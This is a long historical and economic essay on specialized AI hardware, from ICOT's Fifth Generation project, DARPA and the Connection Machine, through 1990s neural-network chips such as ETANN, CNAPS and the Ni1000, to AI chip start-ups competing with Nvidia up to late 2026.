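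ICOT's defense is that it ran a research project and did what it had promised. It declared the project a success in March 1993. Uchida points out that about 30 of the researchers moved to major universities, and that people at 2,200 sites in 45 countries copied ICOT's free software. He also thinks the project was probably the first to make major AI programs run faster almost in proportion to the number of processors. These achievements count in the project's favor, but they are a modest return on $417 million. The hardware is harder to defend. Several universities agreed to take the inference machines when ICOT closed, but no market for them ever appeared, and ICOT had already spent two years making sure its programs could run without them.

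ICOT also planned to port KLIC to several commercial parallel computers, including the CM-5. Its maker, Thinking Machines, had filed for bankruptcy four months before Uchida presented his report.

### From machine intelligence to high-performance computing

The Fifth Generation project alarmed Americans more than it should have. Robert Cooper, then DARPA's director, used the fear of Japan and the Reagan administration's military build-up to win Congress's support for the agency's Strategic Computing program. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe the plan as a pyramid, with better ways of making chips at the bottom, then new computer designs, then AI software, and at the top machines that would run ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a person. According to *Final Report*, an MIT course paper on Thinking Machines, DARPA planned to spend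 $600 million in the first five years. Roland and Shiman put the extra spending on computer research between 1983 and 1993 at $1 billion.

DARPA never got its intelligent machines, but the parallel computers did better than the planners had expected in 1983. DARPA therefore dropped the weak parts of the program and continued the strong ones as "high performance computing". Officials now talked about "grand challenges" in science, such as predicting the climate or working out how proteins fold, instead of machine intelligence.

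DARPA's work then became the largest part of a program that nine federal agencies started in fiscal 1992. According to *High Performance Computing* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, DARPA had $275 million of the program's $796 million for fiscal 1993. That was more than a quarter of the extra money it had spent on Strategic Computing in a decade. About $120 million was for developing computer systems and $50 million for software, and the rest went to networks, basic research and training. The official goal was to reach a trillion operations a second on real scientific problems by 1996. AI was no longer the purpose, but there was more money than before for very fast computers.

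That did not last either. In 1993 the Clinton administration widened the program to support the "information superhighway", GAO later reported. According to the market research firm INPUT, by about 1995 there was a recommendation in Washington to stop paying computer makers to develop hardware. On its history page *High-productivity computing*, DARPA describes 2002 grants of about $3 million each to five companies as the end of "a long drought in government investment in the field".

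### 65,536 small processors

Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine as a graduate student at MIT's AI laboratory. An ordinary computer had one processor, which fetched data from a large memory one piece at a time. Hillis thought this was a poor way to imitate a brain, where millions of cells work at once, and he wanted to put a tiny processor next to every small piece of memory. One intended use was the semantic network, which stores knowledge as concepts joined by links, such as the link from "canary" to "bird". With a processor for each concept, a program could follow thousands of links at the same time.

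In 1983 Hillis founded Thinking Machines with Sheryl Handler, who ran it, and Marvin Minsky, one of the best-known AI researchers at MIT. *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995) reports that private investors put in $16 million and that DARPA awarded the company a $4.5 million contract in 1984.

The first model, the CM-1, went on sale in 1986. It had up to 65,536 processors, each with 4,096 bits of memory. Each processor handled one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers took at least 32 steps. A Lisp machine or minicomputer sent out the instructions, and all the processors carried out the same one at the same time, each on its own data. Each chip held 16 processors, and the network connecting the 4,096 chips could carry a message between any two of them in at most 12 hops.

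This design suited some jobs very well. To add up 65,536 numbers, an ordinary computer does 65,535 additions one after another. The CM-1 could hold one number in each processor, add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish after 16 rounds. Hillis kept the processors simple because AI programs of the time mostly compared symbols and followed links, and seldom did arithmetic on long numbers.

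AI researchers still found the CM-1 hard to use. Each processor had only 4,096 bits of memory, enough for about 500 characters, so a document would not fit in one processor's memory. A Cornell professor who tried to search texts on the machine reported "horrible" results. Loading data was slow because everything had to pass through the host computer. Hillis later admitted that he had been naive about the difficulty of common-sense reasoning, for which researchers lacked good methods as well as fast hardware. Researchers also lacked money for a machine that cost about $5 million, and university laboratories expected large discounts. Taubes says the company sold seven, most with DARPA's help, while Roland and Shiman say it sold a dozen, about half of them to DARPA.

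Scientists had more money and more suitable problems. Simulating airflow or the movement of sound waves through rock requires repeating the same calculation at a vast number of points. But scientists wrote in Fortran, which the CM-1 could not run. It also had no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, the standard way of calculating with very large numbers and fractions, which they needed. The CM-2 of 1987 therefore added a version of Fortran and 2,048 floating-point units, while keeping the 65,536 one-bit processors. According to Hillis, its main buyers were scientific users and oil companies.

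Hillis had designed the one-bit processors for AI, but the head of the company's AI group told Taubes that many of the first customers ignored them and did most of their computing on the floating-point units. For a later version, the CM-200, engineers rewrote the system software to bypass the one-bit processors, which had been slowing the machine down, and programs ran three to five times faster.

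### The change to ordinary chips

By the late 1980s several companies were building parallel computers from the microprocessors used in personal computers and workstations. These machines had far fewer processors than a CM-2, but each processor was much more powerful, and customers could run their existing software. The processors were cheap because chipmakers sold them in such large numbers. Thinking Machines debated for 18 months before it adopted the same approach. In October 1991 it announced the CM-5, which used SPARC processors, the type in Sun's workstations, along with some of the company's own vector processors for arithmetic. Each processor could now run its own instructions instead of executing the same instruction as the others at the same time.

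Taubes reports that the new CM-5 was slower than the CM-2 when Thinking Machines announced it. The standard chips the company had chosen were late, so it shipped some machines with an older generation. Buyers also had trouble finding out how fast the CM-5 was. A NASA official told GAO that he had heard opinions of it ranging from "terrific" to "atrocious" but had seen no measurements.

Choosing SPARC was probably right, but any competitor could buy equally good processors, so Thinking Machines' advantage now had to come from its software and the network between the processors. Intel made its own microprocessors, and Cray and IBM, both far richer than Thinking Machines, had begun crash programs in about 1990 to build parallel computers.

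### One customer with many friends

The company's finances were never strong. It made its first profit in 1989, $700,000 on revenue of $45 million. In 1990 it made $1 million, its largest annual profit, on revenue of about $65 million. Revenue peaked at $92 million in 1992, but the company lost $17 million that year and $20 million in 1993.

Manufacturers sold many of their parallel supercomputers through DARPA. A government laboratory that followed the normal rules could take two or three years to buy a large computer, by which time a new generation was out. DARPA had faster procedures and got discounts through its development contracts. It paid for some machines itself and arranged purchases for the Navy, NASA and others. GAO found that by early 1993 DARPA had placed 24 Connection Machines and 44 Intel systems, having supported the development of both. It had placed no new machines from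 their main rivals, Kendall Square Research, nCUBE and MasPar. Researchers told GAO that two or three copies at important sites were enough to test a prototype.

After the Wall Street Journal reported on this favoritism in August 1991, rivals protested loudly. Taubes puts the subsidies to Thinking Machines at $55 million, or 20% of its revenue to that point. That implies total revenue of $275 million, which seems too high for a company that took in $110 million in 1989 and 1990 together, so the true share was probably larger. The company depended even more on public and academic buyers as a whole. Roland and Shiman estimate that commercial customers bought only about 10% of the 125 Connection Machines sold (elsewhere they give the total as 150).

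Taubes writes that the Bush administration, embarrassed by the story, ended the company's special treatment. GAO's records suggest the change was less abrupt. DARPA placed three CM-5s between November 1992 and January 1993 at a total price of $10.6 million, but it paid only about $1.1 million, and the Navy and NASA paid the rest. DARPA still helped the company find customers, but those customers now had to use their own budgets.

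Taubes rejects the popular explanation that Thinking Machines went bankrupt because science funding fell when the Cold War ended, and the budget figures support him. INPUT's *High-Performance Computing in the Federal Market* (1992) forecast that federal spending in this field would grow from $750 million in fiscal 1992 to $1.52 billion in 1997. Every agency that answered INPUT's survey named Thinking Machines as a top supplier, and INPUT expected it to remain one of the leaders. The company was bankrupt two years later. A public buyer can ruin a supplier without cutting its budget, either by becoming less willing to favor that supplier or by wanting a different product.

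The private market was too small to make up the difference. Intel sold $90 million of massively parallel computers in 1991, which was 34% of the world market, so the whole market was worth only about $265 million. GAO blamed weak software for much of the slow adoption. Programmers had to tell the processors exactly when to exchange data, and had few tools for finding mistakes. Software companies hesitated to write programs for machines that might soon be obsolete.

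Kendall Square Research also failed, though it did not have DARPA's favor. Its founder, Henry Burkhardt, complained that suppliers who depended on government money had no interest in solving customers' problems. Kendall Square designed its own processors and also sold to public laboratories and universities, including Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Cornell. In 1993 it admitted that it had overstated its sales, and it stopped making computers the following year.

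Thinking Machines' managers made the company's position worse. In 1989 Handler signed a ten-year lease at $6 million a year, more than four times as much per square foot as the software company Lotus paid across the street. American Express had bought two Connection Machines, and analysts expected businesses to become the main buyers because they wanted to search their sales records for patterns. Hillis and Handler were slow to pursue these customers, and Hillis later complained that "the real money is in handling Wal-Mart's inventory". Public money had allowed the company to put off pursuing businesses and build the machine its researchers found most interesting, because DARPA would help find users for it.

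By the time a new chief executive of Thinking Machines turned to business customers, the company's debts were too large. Sun and IBM both considered a deal, but neither would take on obligations that included $36 million in future rent. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection on August 17, 1994. Sun bought the hardware business. The rest became a small software company that sold programs for its former competitors' parallel computers, and Oracle bought it in 1999 to get its tools for finding patterns in business data.

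### What became of parallel computing

HPCC Program (1994), a report to Congress from the officials who ran the federal effort, came out in October 1994, two months after the bankruptcy. It counted more than 100 large parallel systems in operation at over a dozen research centers. Many large parallel designs used hundreds or thousands of standard microprocessors. DARPA had been right that supercomputers would become parallel, and Roland and Shiman credit its program with showing other designers that this could work.

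Software was also making the machines more interchangeable. ICOT's parallel version of KLIC used Parallel Virtual Machine, a free program that gave processors a standard way to send each other messages and ran on most of the new parallel computers. Programmers who used it could change suppliers with much less rewriting. This helped customers but made it harder for small companies to charge extra for unusual machines.

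Many of Thinking Machines' hardware engineers went to Sun, where they helped design the Enterprise series, parallel computers that Sun built around its own standard processors.

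## Neural-network chips of the 1990s

Lisp machines and Japan's inference machines ran programs that reasoned with symbols and rules. Other companies of the period built chips for neural networks, the approach that most AI researchers later adopted instead. Intel announced one in 1989, and the blog Computer Architecture Today lists more than a dozen other products, from companies including IBM, Siemens and Philips. Omondi and Rajapakse (2006), in *FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, judge most of these efforts unsuccessful because such machines never came into wide use.

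A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and outputs a number that depends on the total. Chipmakers counted each multiplication and its addition as one connection and advertised speed in connections per second.

### Three designs

Intel's 80170, better known as ETANN (electrically trainable analog neural network), had 64 neurons and 10,240 connections. Each connection had a memory cell that stored its weight as an electric charge. When a voltage representing an input reached the cell, the cell let through a current proportional to the input times the weight. The currents from all of a neuron's connections flowed into one wire, which added them up without any logic circuits. The chip could process all its connections about 195,000 times a second, or about 2 billion connections per second.

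Analog circuits are imprecise, and ETANN's weights were precise to only about 6 bits, or 64 levels. A PC calculated the weights, and a separate training unit that Intel sold wrote them onto the chip. Training with the chip connected could compensate for flaws in its circuits.

Adaptive Solutions, which the engineer Dan Hammerstrom founded in Oregon in 1988, used digital circuits instead. Its CNAPS chip had 64 small processors, each with 4,096 bytes of memory for weights. *CNAPS* (Hammerstrom and Tahara, 1991) describes how the chip broadcast one input to all 64 processors in every clock cycle, and how each processor multiplied it by its own weight and added the product to a running total. At 25 million cycles a second, this came to 1.6 billion connections per second. As in the first Connection Machines, all the processors ran the same instruction at the same time. Customers could write their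 own programs, so the chip could run any learning method and also process images.

Intel and the Rhode Island company Nestor introduced the Ni1000 in 1993, with $1.6 million in grants from DARPA and the Navy. It was also digital, but it compared each new input with stored examples. To recognize a handwritten letter, a computer would first reduce the letter's image to as many as 256 numbers of 5 bits each. The chip held up to 1,024 typical patterns in the same form. It subtracted each number in a stored pattern from the matching number in the new image and added up the differences, ignoring minus signs (Park, Buckmann and colleagues, 1993, *A 40,000 Pattern/sec Recognition Accelerator with Learning Capability*). If the sum for a stored "A" fell below a threshold, the chip reported an A.

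| Chip | What one chip could hold | Claimed speed | Compared with ordinary hardware | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETANN | 10,240 weights | 2 billion connections per second | 80 times the peak of a 1991 accelerator board, HNC's Balboa 860 | $940 |
| CNAPS | 262,144 weights of 8 bits | 1.6 billion connections per second | With one chip, 6 seconds to train a network that took a workstation over 4 hours | $55,000 for a four-chip system |
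| Ni1000 | 1,024 patterns of 256 numbers | 40,000 patterns per second | Thousands of characters per second, against 10 to 100 on a PC | $500 to $1,000 |

### The speed claims

The comparison with a workstation comes from a press release, *Adaptive Solutions Announces CNAPS System* (Haynes, 1991). The network was NetTalk, which learns to pronounce English text and was then the usual benchmark. It had 203 inputs, 64 neurons in its middle layer and 26 outputs, for a total of 14,656 connections. Hammerstrom and Tahara's test used 76,700 training examples, counting repeats, so it required about 1.1 billion weight updates.

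If the workstation took four hours for the same work, it managed only 78,000 updates a second. Such workstations ran at roughly 20 to 40 million cycles a second, so each update took 250 to 500 cycles, although it needs only a few multiplications and additions. Probably nobody had tuned the workstation's program, and a good one would have been several times faster. Omondi and Rajapakse (2002), in *Neural Networks in FPGAs*, complain that such comparisons were typical. Designers often didn't specify the ordinary computer, and they compared neural hardware running almost no extra software with a processor "with many added layers of software".

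NetTalk also suited CNAPS unusually well, because its middle layer had exactly one neuron for each processor. A smaller network would have left many of the processors idle. Ienne, Cornu and Kuhn (1996), in *Special-purpose digital hardware for neural networks*, trained a small network on two of the machines they surveyed. Most runs were either slower than on a workstation or only moderately faster.

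The Ni1000 was slower in practice than Intel and Nestor had announced. In 1995 Nestor previewed a card that held up to four of the chips. According to Pen-Based Computing's *Nestor Previews PCI 4000 Recognition Accelerator* (1995), each chip ran at 16.5 MHz instead of the original 40 MHz and classified a little over 10,000 patterns a second. A customer needed four chips to get the speed announced for one in 1993.

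### What became of the products

Intel's ETANN chip came more from enthusiasm for neural networks than from customer demand. The Computer History Museum traces it to a recruiting trip in the winter of 1987–88, when the Intel engineer Bruce McCormick talked about neural networks with Carver Mead, a chip designer at Caltech. McCormick wanted to test them using Intel's memory technology. The columnist John Dvorak, whom the museum quotes, wrote at the time, "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." The museum mentions an attempt to use the chip in a missile seeker but gives no sales figures.

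Intel stopped selling neural chips in 1994. It kept manufacturing the Ni1000, but Nestor took over the sole right to sell it. The news site Tech Monitor noted that Nestor had worked on neural networks for 19 years without making a profit, and hoped that the chip would change this.

Nestor eventually found customers for software rather than chips. According to Nestor's *Form 10-K* (2001), products that detected fraud and managed similar risks brought in about 94% of its revenue in 2000. These products used neural networks but ran on standard servers. Nestor had installed the first version at Mellon Bank in 1993, the year the Ni1000 appeared. The bank told Nestor that the software found 20 times as many frauds as its old rule-based system, while staff reviewed only a third as many accounts.

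Inova, which was making the CNAPS chip for Adaptive Solutions, went out of business before the launch, and Adaptive Solutions hired the four people who had worked on the chip. Mitsubishi and Sharp tried the design for reading Japanese characters. Scan-Optics, which made form-reading machines, agreed to a deal that could be worth $2.5 million over two years. Adaptive Solutions also bought a stake in Mimetics, a French software company that would convert its character-recognition program to run on CNAPS.

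The company's filings show how little this brought in:

| Period | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 1995 | $1.8 million | $3.3 million |
| First quarter of 1996 | $3.8 million | $0.5 million |
| Second quarter of 1996 | $1.5 million | $2.9 million |
| First quarter of 1997 | $0.7 million | $0.3 million |

Adaptive Solutions (1996) told investors in July 1996 that its good quarter early that year had depended heavily on two large customers, and that neither had placed another contract. The company had already announced that it would lay off about 30 of its 51 employees. It closed its California chip plant and stopped developing its next processor. Adaptive Solutions' *Form 10-Q* (1997) lists accumulated losses of $27.3 million. By then the company planned to move gradually from its own chip to processors from Intel and Motorola.

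### Why so few people needed them

In *VLSI Implementations of Learning and Memory Systems*, Mark Holler compared ETANN, which he had helped develop, with eight other chips, including an early version of CNAPS. The fastest, from AT&T Bell Labs, processed 80 billion connections per second but stored at most about 32,000 weights. None of the nine had yet been proven in a real application.

Holler thought that all of these chips had far too few weights for their speed. Neurons in the brain fire about 100 times a second, so the brain uses each of its "weights" about that often. Speech and handwriting arrive at a human pace, so Holler concluded that a chip for such tasks should also use each weight about 100 times a second. A machine doing a billion connections per second would therefore need 10 million weights. ETANN had about a thousandth as many and used each one 195,000 times a second. Holler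 called such chips "supersonic slugs" and thought they were unlikely to become a big business soon.

The figure of 100 is speculative, since he supports it with a loose argument about how rounding errors build up in the brain, but the practical point doesn't depend on it. NetTalk works through a text one letter at a time, and HNC's board, at its peak speed, could have run a network of that size about 1,700 times a second, far more than speech requires. Only training was slow, and a user who had to train a network once could leave a workstation running overnight instead of spending $55,000.

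Low precision is a weaker explanation for these chips' poor sales. It was a real handicap for ETANN, which had only 64 levels per weight. Training adjusts weights by small amounts, and many of these adjustments would have been lost to rounding. But CNAPS sold badly even though it could use 16 bits, and Hammerstrom and Tahara found no appreciable difference on NetTalk between 16-bit whole numbers and 32-bit floating-point numbers.

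A lack of applications did matter, and Tech Monitor described Adaptive Solutions as "still in great need of applications" when the company bought its stake in Mimetics. Even where neural networks were useful, they were often a small part of the job. In one of Hammerstrom and Tahara's examples, CNAPS took 100 milliseconds to extract the features from a second of speech and only 23 to run the neural network. If an ordinary computer divided its time in the same way, a chip that only ran the network could have shortened the job by less than a fifth. Nestor's success with fraud detection suggests that businesses would pay for neural networks that solved an expensive problem, but they didn't need special hardware to run them.

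Omondi argued in the paper *Neurocomputers: A Dead End?* that conventional processors were the only reasonable choice for neural networks. He and Rajapakse repeated the argument in 2002, when ordinary processors had passed a billion cycles a second. They thought designers had treated parallelism as a goal in itself, while customers cared only whether a program ran fast enough. This was good advice in 2002, but GPUs overturned it within about ten years.

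Adaptive Solutions' own plans support Omondi. In 1996 the company adopted Intel's MMX, a set of instructions that let a PC processor perform one operation on several short numbers at once, much as CNAPS did. The first MMX processors went on sale in January 1997. At 200 MHz they could do at most 800 million 16-bit multiplications a second, matching a CNAPS chip's peak, and this capability was included in the price of a new PC.

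Competition from ordinary chips only partly explains the failure of neural-network chips. CNAPS's two big customers stopped ordering in the spring of 1996, months before anyone could buy an MMX processor, and Intel had given up on neural chips two years earlier. Faster PCs help explain why Adaptive Solutions never finished its next chip, but they are a weaker explanation for why so few people bought the first one, when it still far outperformed PCs on suitable problems. Most potential customers had small networks that their existing computers could run.

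### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better. Her main example is neural networks, which unsuitable hardware held back for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need. Progress sped up only after researchers began using GPUs, which were designed for graphics. Hooker cites a 2012 Google experiment that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

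The chips of the 1990s fit this argument poorly. Companies built hardware specifically for neural networks and some researchers bought it, but neural networks still succeeded only later. There was also more of this hardware than Hooker acknowledges. She lists the Ring Array Processor of 1989 among machines designed to favor logic programming, but its designers called it a peripheral for "connectionist applications", meaning neural networks.

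Hooker attributes the failure of some neural chips to a lack of shared software, the high cost of each new version, and the absence of a consumer market to pay for them. The evidence on software supports her. CNAPS had its own assembly language and its own version of C, so a program written for it could not run on an ETANN. Ienne and colleagues found that support software was only beginning to become versatile enough for many researchers.

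The chips were arguably too small to be a fair test of deep networks. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 using two GPUs, had about 60 million weights. Storing them at 16 bits each would have taken about 460 CNAPS chips, in systems worth $6.3 million at the 1991 list price, a little more than the cost of a Connection Machine. A few rich laboratories might have been able to afford that, but ordinary researchers could not. By 2012 they could use graphics cards that cost a few hundred dollars, because video-game players had paid for the cards' development.

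This reply is convincing about cost, but researchers in the 1990s also lacked data. The 2012 network learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs, while NetTalk's training set had about 5,000 examples. No comparable collection of labeled photographs existed in 1991, so a laboratory with 460 CNAPS chips would have had little to train a network on. Hooker accepts that a breakthrough needs several things at once and that lacking any one of them can stop it. That version of her argument fits the 1990s, but it would fit almost any failure, and she admits that it is hard to tell how an idea would have done on different hardware. The chips of the 1990s do count against a simpler version, in which only a lack of specialized chips held neural networks back.

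In 1991 Hammerstrom correctly predicted that neural networks would spread from industrial systems to consumer products, but the chipmaker Adaptive Solutions didn't get enough customers before its money ran out. Its operations used $1.3 million in the first three months of 1997, and at the end of March it had $3.3 million in cash, enough for about seven months at that rate. Neural networks didn't succeed on GPUs until 15 years later.

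## Chip start-ups against Nvidia, 2012 to 2026

The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 were Nvidia products for video-game players. GPUs are specialized hardware too, and by Thompson and Spanuth's formula they needed a very large market to pay off while ordinary processors were improving quickly. Games supplied that market, with players buying tens of millions of graphics cards a year. To draw a scene, a GPU runs the same short program on millions of pixels, which is close to the arithmetic of a neural network.

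AI contributed little to Nvidia's revenue at first. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2016, Nvidia spent $1.33 billion on research and development, while its data-center business brought in $339 million, about 7% of revenue. Nvidia would have built nearly the same GPUs for games without any sales to AI researchers, whereas Adaptive Solutions had to recover the cost of its neural chip from a handful of customers.

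To program the cards, researchers at first had to disguise their calculations as graphics, for example by storing a matrix as an image. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let them write GPU programs in a version of C. It ran on ordinary gaming cards, so a student could learn it on a home computer and later run the same program in a data center. The CNAPS chip also had its own version of C, but using it required a $55,000 system.

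### What software lock-in consists of

The lowest level consists of kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU itself. A kernel that multiplies matrices divides the work among thousands of threads, each calculating a few of the results. An Nvidia GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and a group is fast only if its threads read neighboring numbers together and keep those they will reuse in a small memory on the chip. A kernel written without regard to this gives correct answers, but may run at a few percent of the speed of a tuned one. The tuning is also specific to one kind of chip. AMD's data-center accelerators run threads in groups of 64, so an excellent Nvidia kernel may be mediocre on them even after it has been ported.

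Most programmers never write a kernel, because Nvidia supplies libraries of them. One library handles matrix multiplication, another the standard operations of neural networks, and a third the exchange of data between GPUs. Nvidia's engineers retune the libraries for every new chip, so customers' old programs get faster without the customers doing any work. A rival has to write and maintain its own versions of these libraries.

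Researchers describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which sits above the libraries and picks a kernel for each step. PyTorch has more than 2,000 operators, counting variants, but its developers have reduced them to about 250 basic ones that the maker of a new chip can start from. Frameworks can also weaken lock-in, because a model written purely in PyTorch need not contain Nvidia-specific code. Stratechery's *Nvidia On the Mountaintop*, from 2023, treats Meta's support for PyTorch as an example of big customers trying to get around Nvidia's advantages. But frameworks lose popularity, and chipmakers then have to support their replacements. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said people once expected Google's TensorFlow to dominate but PyTorch is now much bigger. Google had developed its TPUs alongside TensorFlow and later had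 to make them work well with PyTorch.

Engineers are also used to Nvidia's tools for finding errors and slow code, and most published research code is written for Nvidia GPUs. A team that chooses an unusual chip will sometimes be the first to run into a bug and can ask only the manufacturer for help.

The last layer is the network, since the largest models need thousands of chips. During training, the chips combine their results after every step, and a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox for about $7 billion in 2020 and now sells racks of 72 connected GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia resets the economics of AI factories, again* (2026) repeats an argument by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that better networking is worth $5 billion if it raises the use of a $50 billion data center by 10%. Huang sells this equipment, and his calculation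 assumes that somebody wants the extra computing. Still, it shows why a start-up that has only a fast chip will struggle to sell it for training.

### What it takes to move a model

If a company switches from Nvidia to another maker's chips to train its next language model, telling the framework to use them may take only a few lines of code. The company then has to find the operations that the new chip's software lacks or runs slowly, and rewrite any kernels its engineers wrote for Nvidia. It also has to compare the results, because chips round numbers and order their additions differently, and a small discrepancy can spoil a training run weeks later. The best way to divide the model among the chips will also change, since it depends on their memory and network. Finally, the engineers do test runs to look for crashes.

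Inference, which means running a finished model, is much easier to move to a new chip than training is. It uses fewer kinds of operation, mistakes show up quickly, and many customers use the same few openly available models, so a chipmaker can adapt each model once for all of them. A chipmaker can also run the models in its own data center and sell the output. Customers then send in text and get text back without needing to know which chip produced it.

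### Nervana, Wave Computing and Graphcore

Nervana Systems opened in San Diego in 2014 and had raised about $24 million when Intel bought it in August 2016, reportedly for at least $350 million. Its founders understood software well, and one of its engineers had written GPU kernels that outperformed Nvidia's own. The founders promised a chip that would train neural networks about ten times as fast as the GPUs then available.

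Nervana's chip was due in 2017, but Intel didn't launch it until November 2019. Its peak speed was 119 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's V100 had reached 125 trillion two years earlier, nearly six times the roughly 21 trillion of Nvidia's previous chip, because Nvidia had added special circuits for matrix multiplication to its GPUs. Nervana's plan might have worked if the chip had launched on time, but the two-year delay erased its advantage.

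In December 2019 Intel paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, another designer of accelerators, and early in 2020 it stopped developing Nervana's training chip. Nervana's investors had done well, so Intel bore the loss. Intel hoped to sell $500 million of Habana's chips in 2024 but missed that target, and gave the difficulty of the software as one reason. Intel had money, factories and a customer in almost every data center, so it's hard to blame these failures on the usual weaknesses of a small company.

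Wave Computing, in California, raised more than $200 million for a dataflow chip, in which thousands of small processors each start work as soon as their data arrives. In 2018 it bought MIPS, a long-established designer of general-purpose processors. Wave filed for bankruptcy in April 2020. It emerged the next year under the name MIPS and went back to designing general-purpose processors.

Graphcore, in Bristol, lasted longer and is better documented. Its chip had more than 1,000 processor cores, each with its own memory. UKTN's *Bristol chip firm Graphcore seeks new investment as losses widen* (2023) reports that a 2020 funding round valued the company at $2.8 billion. XPU.pub's *SoftBank Acquires Beleaguered Graphcore* (2024) puts its 2019 revenue at $10 million and says that revenue never reached that level again. Revenue was $5 million in 2021 and $2.7 million in 2022, when the company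 lost $204.6 million before tax. The venture firm Sequoia wrote down its stake in Graphcore in 2023, which discouraged other investors.

Graphcore's chief executive predicted in 2019 that revenue would reach $1 billion by 2024. It was $4 million in 2023, according to Sifted's *Graphcore — bought by SoftBank for $600m+ — made $4m in revenue in 2023* (2024). SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, bought Graphcore in July 2024. The price was over $600 million, less than the nearly $700 million investors had put in, according to people who spoke to Sifted for *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024).

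Graphcore blamed the wider economy for its bad 2022, a weak explanation given that Nvidia's data-center revenue grew by about 40% in nearly the same period. Export controls better explain part of the trouble, since they forced Graphcore to close its operations in China, as BeBeez reports, but sales were tiny before that. The chip design had also suited smaller models. Graphcore's 2020 chip held 0.9 gigabytes of data, while the weights of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the same year, fill 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each and would have needed about 390 chips. Graphcore's systems could keep weights in slower memory outside the chip, but fast memory had been the main reason to buy Graphcore's chips.

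### Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova in late 2026

The best-known survivors now concentrate on inference, particularly a phase called decode. A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill, which involves a lot of arithmetic and suits a GPU. In decode, it writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The hardware has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token, so memory speed usually determines how fast the model writes. A GPU serves many users with each reading of the weights, which keeps costs down but makes each user wait longer. Groq and Cerebras put much faster memory on the chip itself.

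Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, had helped design Google's first TPU. In September 2025 investors valued Groq at $6.9 billion. Three months later Nvidia licensed Groq's technology for about $20 billion and hired Ross along with Groq's president and other engineers (Dina, 2026, *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*). Wheatley (2026) reported in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* that by August 2026 Nvidia had an inference system based on Groq's designs in full production.

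What remained of Groq raised $650 million in June to rent out computing from 13 data centers. Most of its staff had gone to Nvidia, according to ServerNews' *Круг замкнулся* (2026). It has since joined Nvidia's partner program for cloud companies and plans to install the Nvidia systems that use its former technology. Customers who wanted an alternative to Nvidia now have one fewer. Groq's investors made a great deal of money, so this was not a collapse. But some former engineers are suing the board, which they accuse of withholding billions of dollars from other shareholders, according to Downing's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (2026).

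Cerebras makes each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer, about as large as a dinner plate. It went public in 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $210.8 million, up 55% from a year earlier. Hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million, while cloud and other services grew to $141.9 million, two-thirds of the total. Selling a service removes the customer's cost of switching, but Cerebras has to pay for the machines and data centers itself. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was only 20%, according to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), and its operating expenses were larger than its revenue.

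Cerebras also gives major customers warrants, or rights to acquire its shares, which amount to a discount in stock and reduced its reported revenue by $36.4 million in the quarter. Its order backlog was $26 billion at the end of September, according to *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026). Cerebras expects core revenue of about $950 million for 2026, so the backlog equals about 27 years of sales at that rate, and the company will have to grow enormously to deliver it. A significant part of the backlog comes from OpenAI. Cerebras has depended on one customer before, the Abu Dhabi company G42, which accounted for 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024. It has now signed Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, but these deals seem small, because the backlog grew by only $1 billion in the quarter.

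SambaNova's valuation has swung more than those of the other start-ups. Investors valued it at $5 billion in 2021. Intel later discussed buying it for about $1.6 billion, but the talks failed, according to 董 in *英特尔背书，AI芯片新秀SambaNova估值或达百亿，四个月内暴涨五倍*. A funding round valued the company at about $2 billion in February 2026, and another valued it at $11 billion in July. According to Dina (2026), in *SambaNova raises fresh funding at an $11bn valuation*, the company has raised close to $1.5 billion in total, and the jump in its valuation reflects investors' eagerness for any credible alternative to Nvidia.

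SambaNova's revenue is not public, so its $11 billion valuation is hard to judge. The company announced in *SambaNova Completes First Close of $1 Billion Financing at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026) that the bank JPMorganChase is a customer. The private equity firm Vista has promised $3.5 billion of business through a planned cloud company, but it is also an investor. Intel is a customer too and owns about 9% of SambaNova, and Intel's chief executive is SambaNova's executive chairman. SambaNova's chief executive says its chips need a tenth of the power of Nvidia's GPUs, but the company no longer presents them mainly as a replacement. It prefers to have GPUs handle the prefill phase and its own chips handle the decode phase.

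### Buyers who design their own chips

Google and Amazon have done what these start-ups could not, because they were their own first customers. Google's programmers could rewrite its services to suit the TPU. Amazon followed with an accelerator called Trainium.

Amazon and Google both present their chips as cheaper than Nvidia's. When Amazon released Trainium2 in late 2024, it claimed 30% to 40% better price-performance than its own GPU services, meaning the same work would cost 23% to 29% less. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in 2025 that Google paid roughly 40% less to own and run its newest TPU than it would for a comparable Nvidia chip. Amazon's figure is advertising and SemiAnalysis's comes from an outsider's model, but savings of this size are plausible because Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in fiscal 2025, so hardware that cost Nvidia $1 sold for $4.

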